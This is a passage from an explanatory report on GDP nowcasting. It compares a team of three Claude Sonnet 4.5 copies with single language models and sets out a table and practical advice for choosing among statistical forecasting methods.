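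In July and August 2026 the researchers tested a different set-up, in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gathered evidence, a second checked it independently and a third reconciled their estimates. This team scored +0.020, compared with −0.080 for the same model working alone and −0.118 for GPT-5. Its estimates stayed much closer to the consensus, probably because combining two estimates cancelled some of their errors. The test lasted about a month, and the difference in score between the team and the single model could be due to chance.

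All four language models date from 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger ones, so the results are a weak guide to what a language model could do in December 2026. They do show that a general-purpose model could already come close to a professional consensus across many indicators without a purpose-built statistical system, though two quarters are too few to establish its accuracy for GDP.

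### Choosing a method

The length of the GDP series and the number of indicators narrow the choice of method. The limits in this table are rough judgements based on the results above, not tested thresholds.

| Data | Reasonable starting point | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 50 quarters, few indicators | Bridge equation | Early in the quarter, accuracy depends on the forecasts of missing months |
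| Under about 50 quarters, many indicators | Regression on one or two factors | Strongest evidence for the three-pass filter comes from simulations |
| Over about 70 quarters, dozens of indicators | Dynamic factor model, with Elastic Net as a rival | The ranking of the two differs between countries |
| Detailed monthly data on GDP components | Component model, especially in the last six weeks | Takes much more work to maintain |

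With 50 to 70 quarters of data, it is worth comparing the simpler and larger models at the offsets that matter for the decision. The Dutch results suggest adding indicators cautiously.

Being easy to explain can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. A bridge equation with three indicators is the easiest to explain to a committee, while a dynamic factor model's news decomposition helps to explain revisions. Elastic Net shows which indicators it uses, but it may replace one with a closely related series when the forecaster re-estimates the model, so its coefficients are a poor basis for an economic explanation.

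In a sudden crisis, forecasters should compare the model's figure with a current professional consensus and be willing to adjust it. They should also publish the unadjusted figure, so that others can later measure whether judgement improved the forecast.

For now, random forests, neural networks and language models are best run alongside an established method. A forecaster using a language model should save the instructions, the model version and every estimate with its date, because nobody can repeat the test fairly once the official figure is known. Each year adds only four GDP outcomes, even if the model produces estimates hourly, so testing it on monthly figures such as retail sales will show sooner whether it is accurate.
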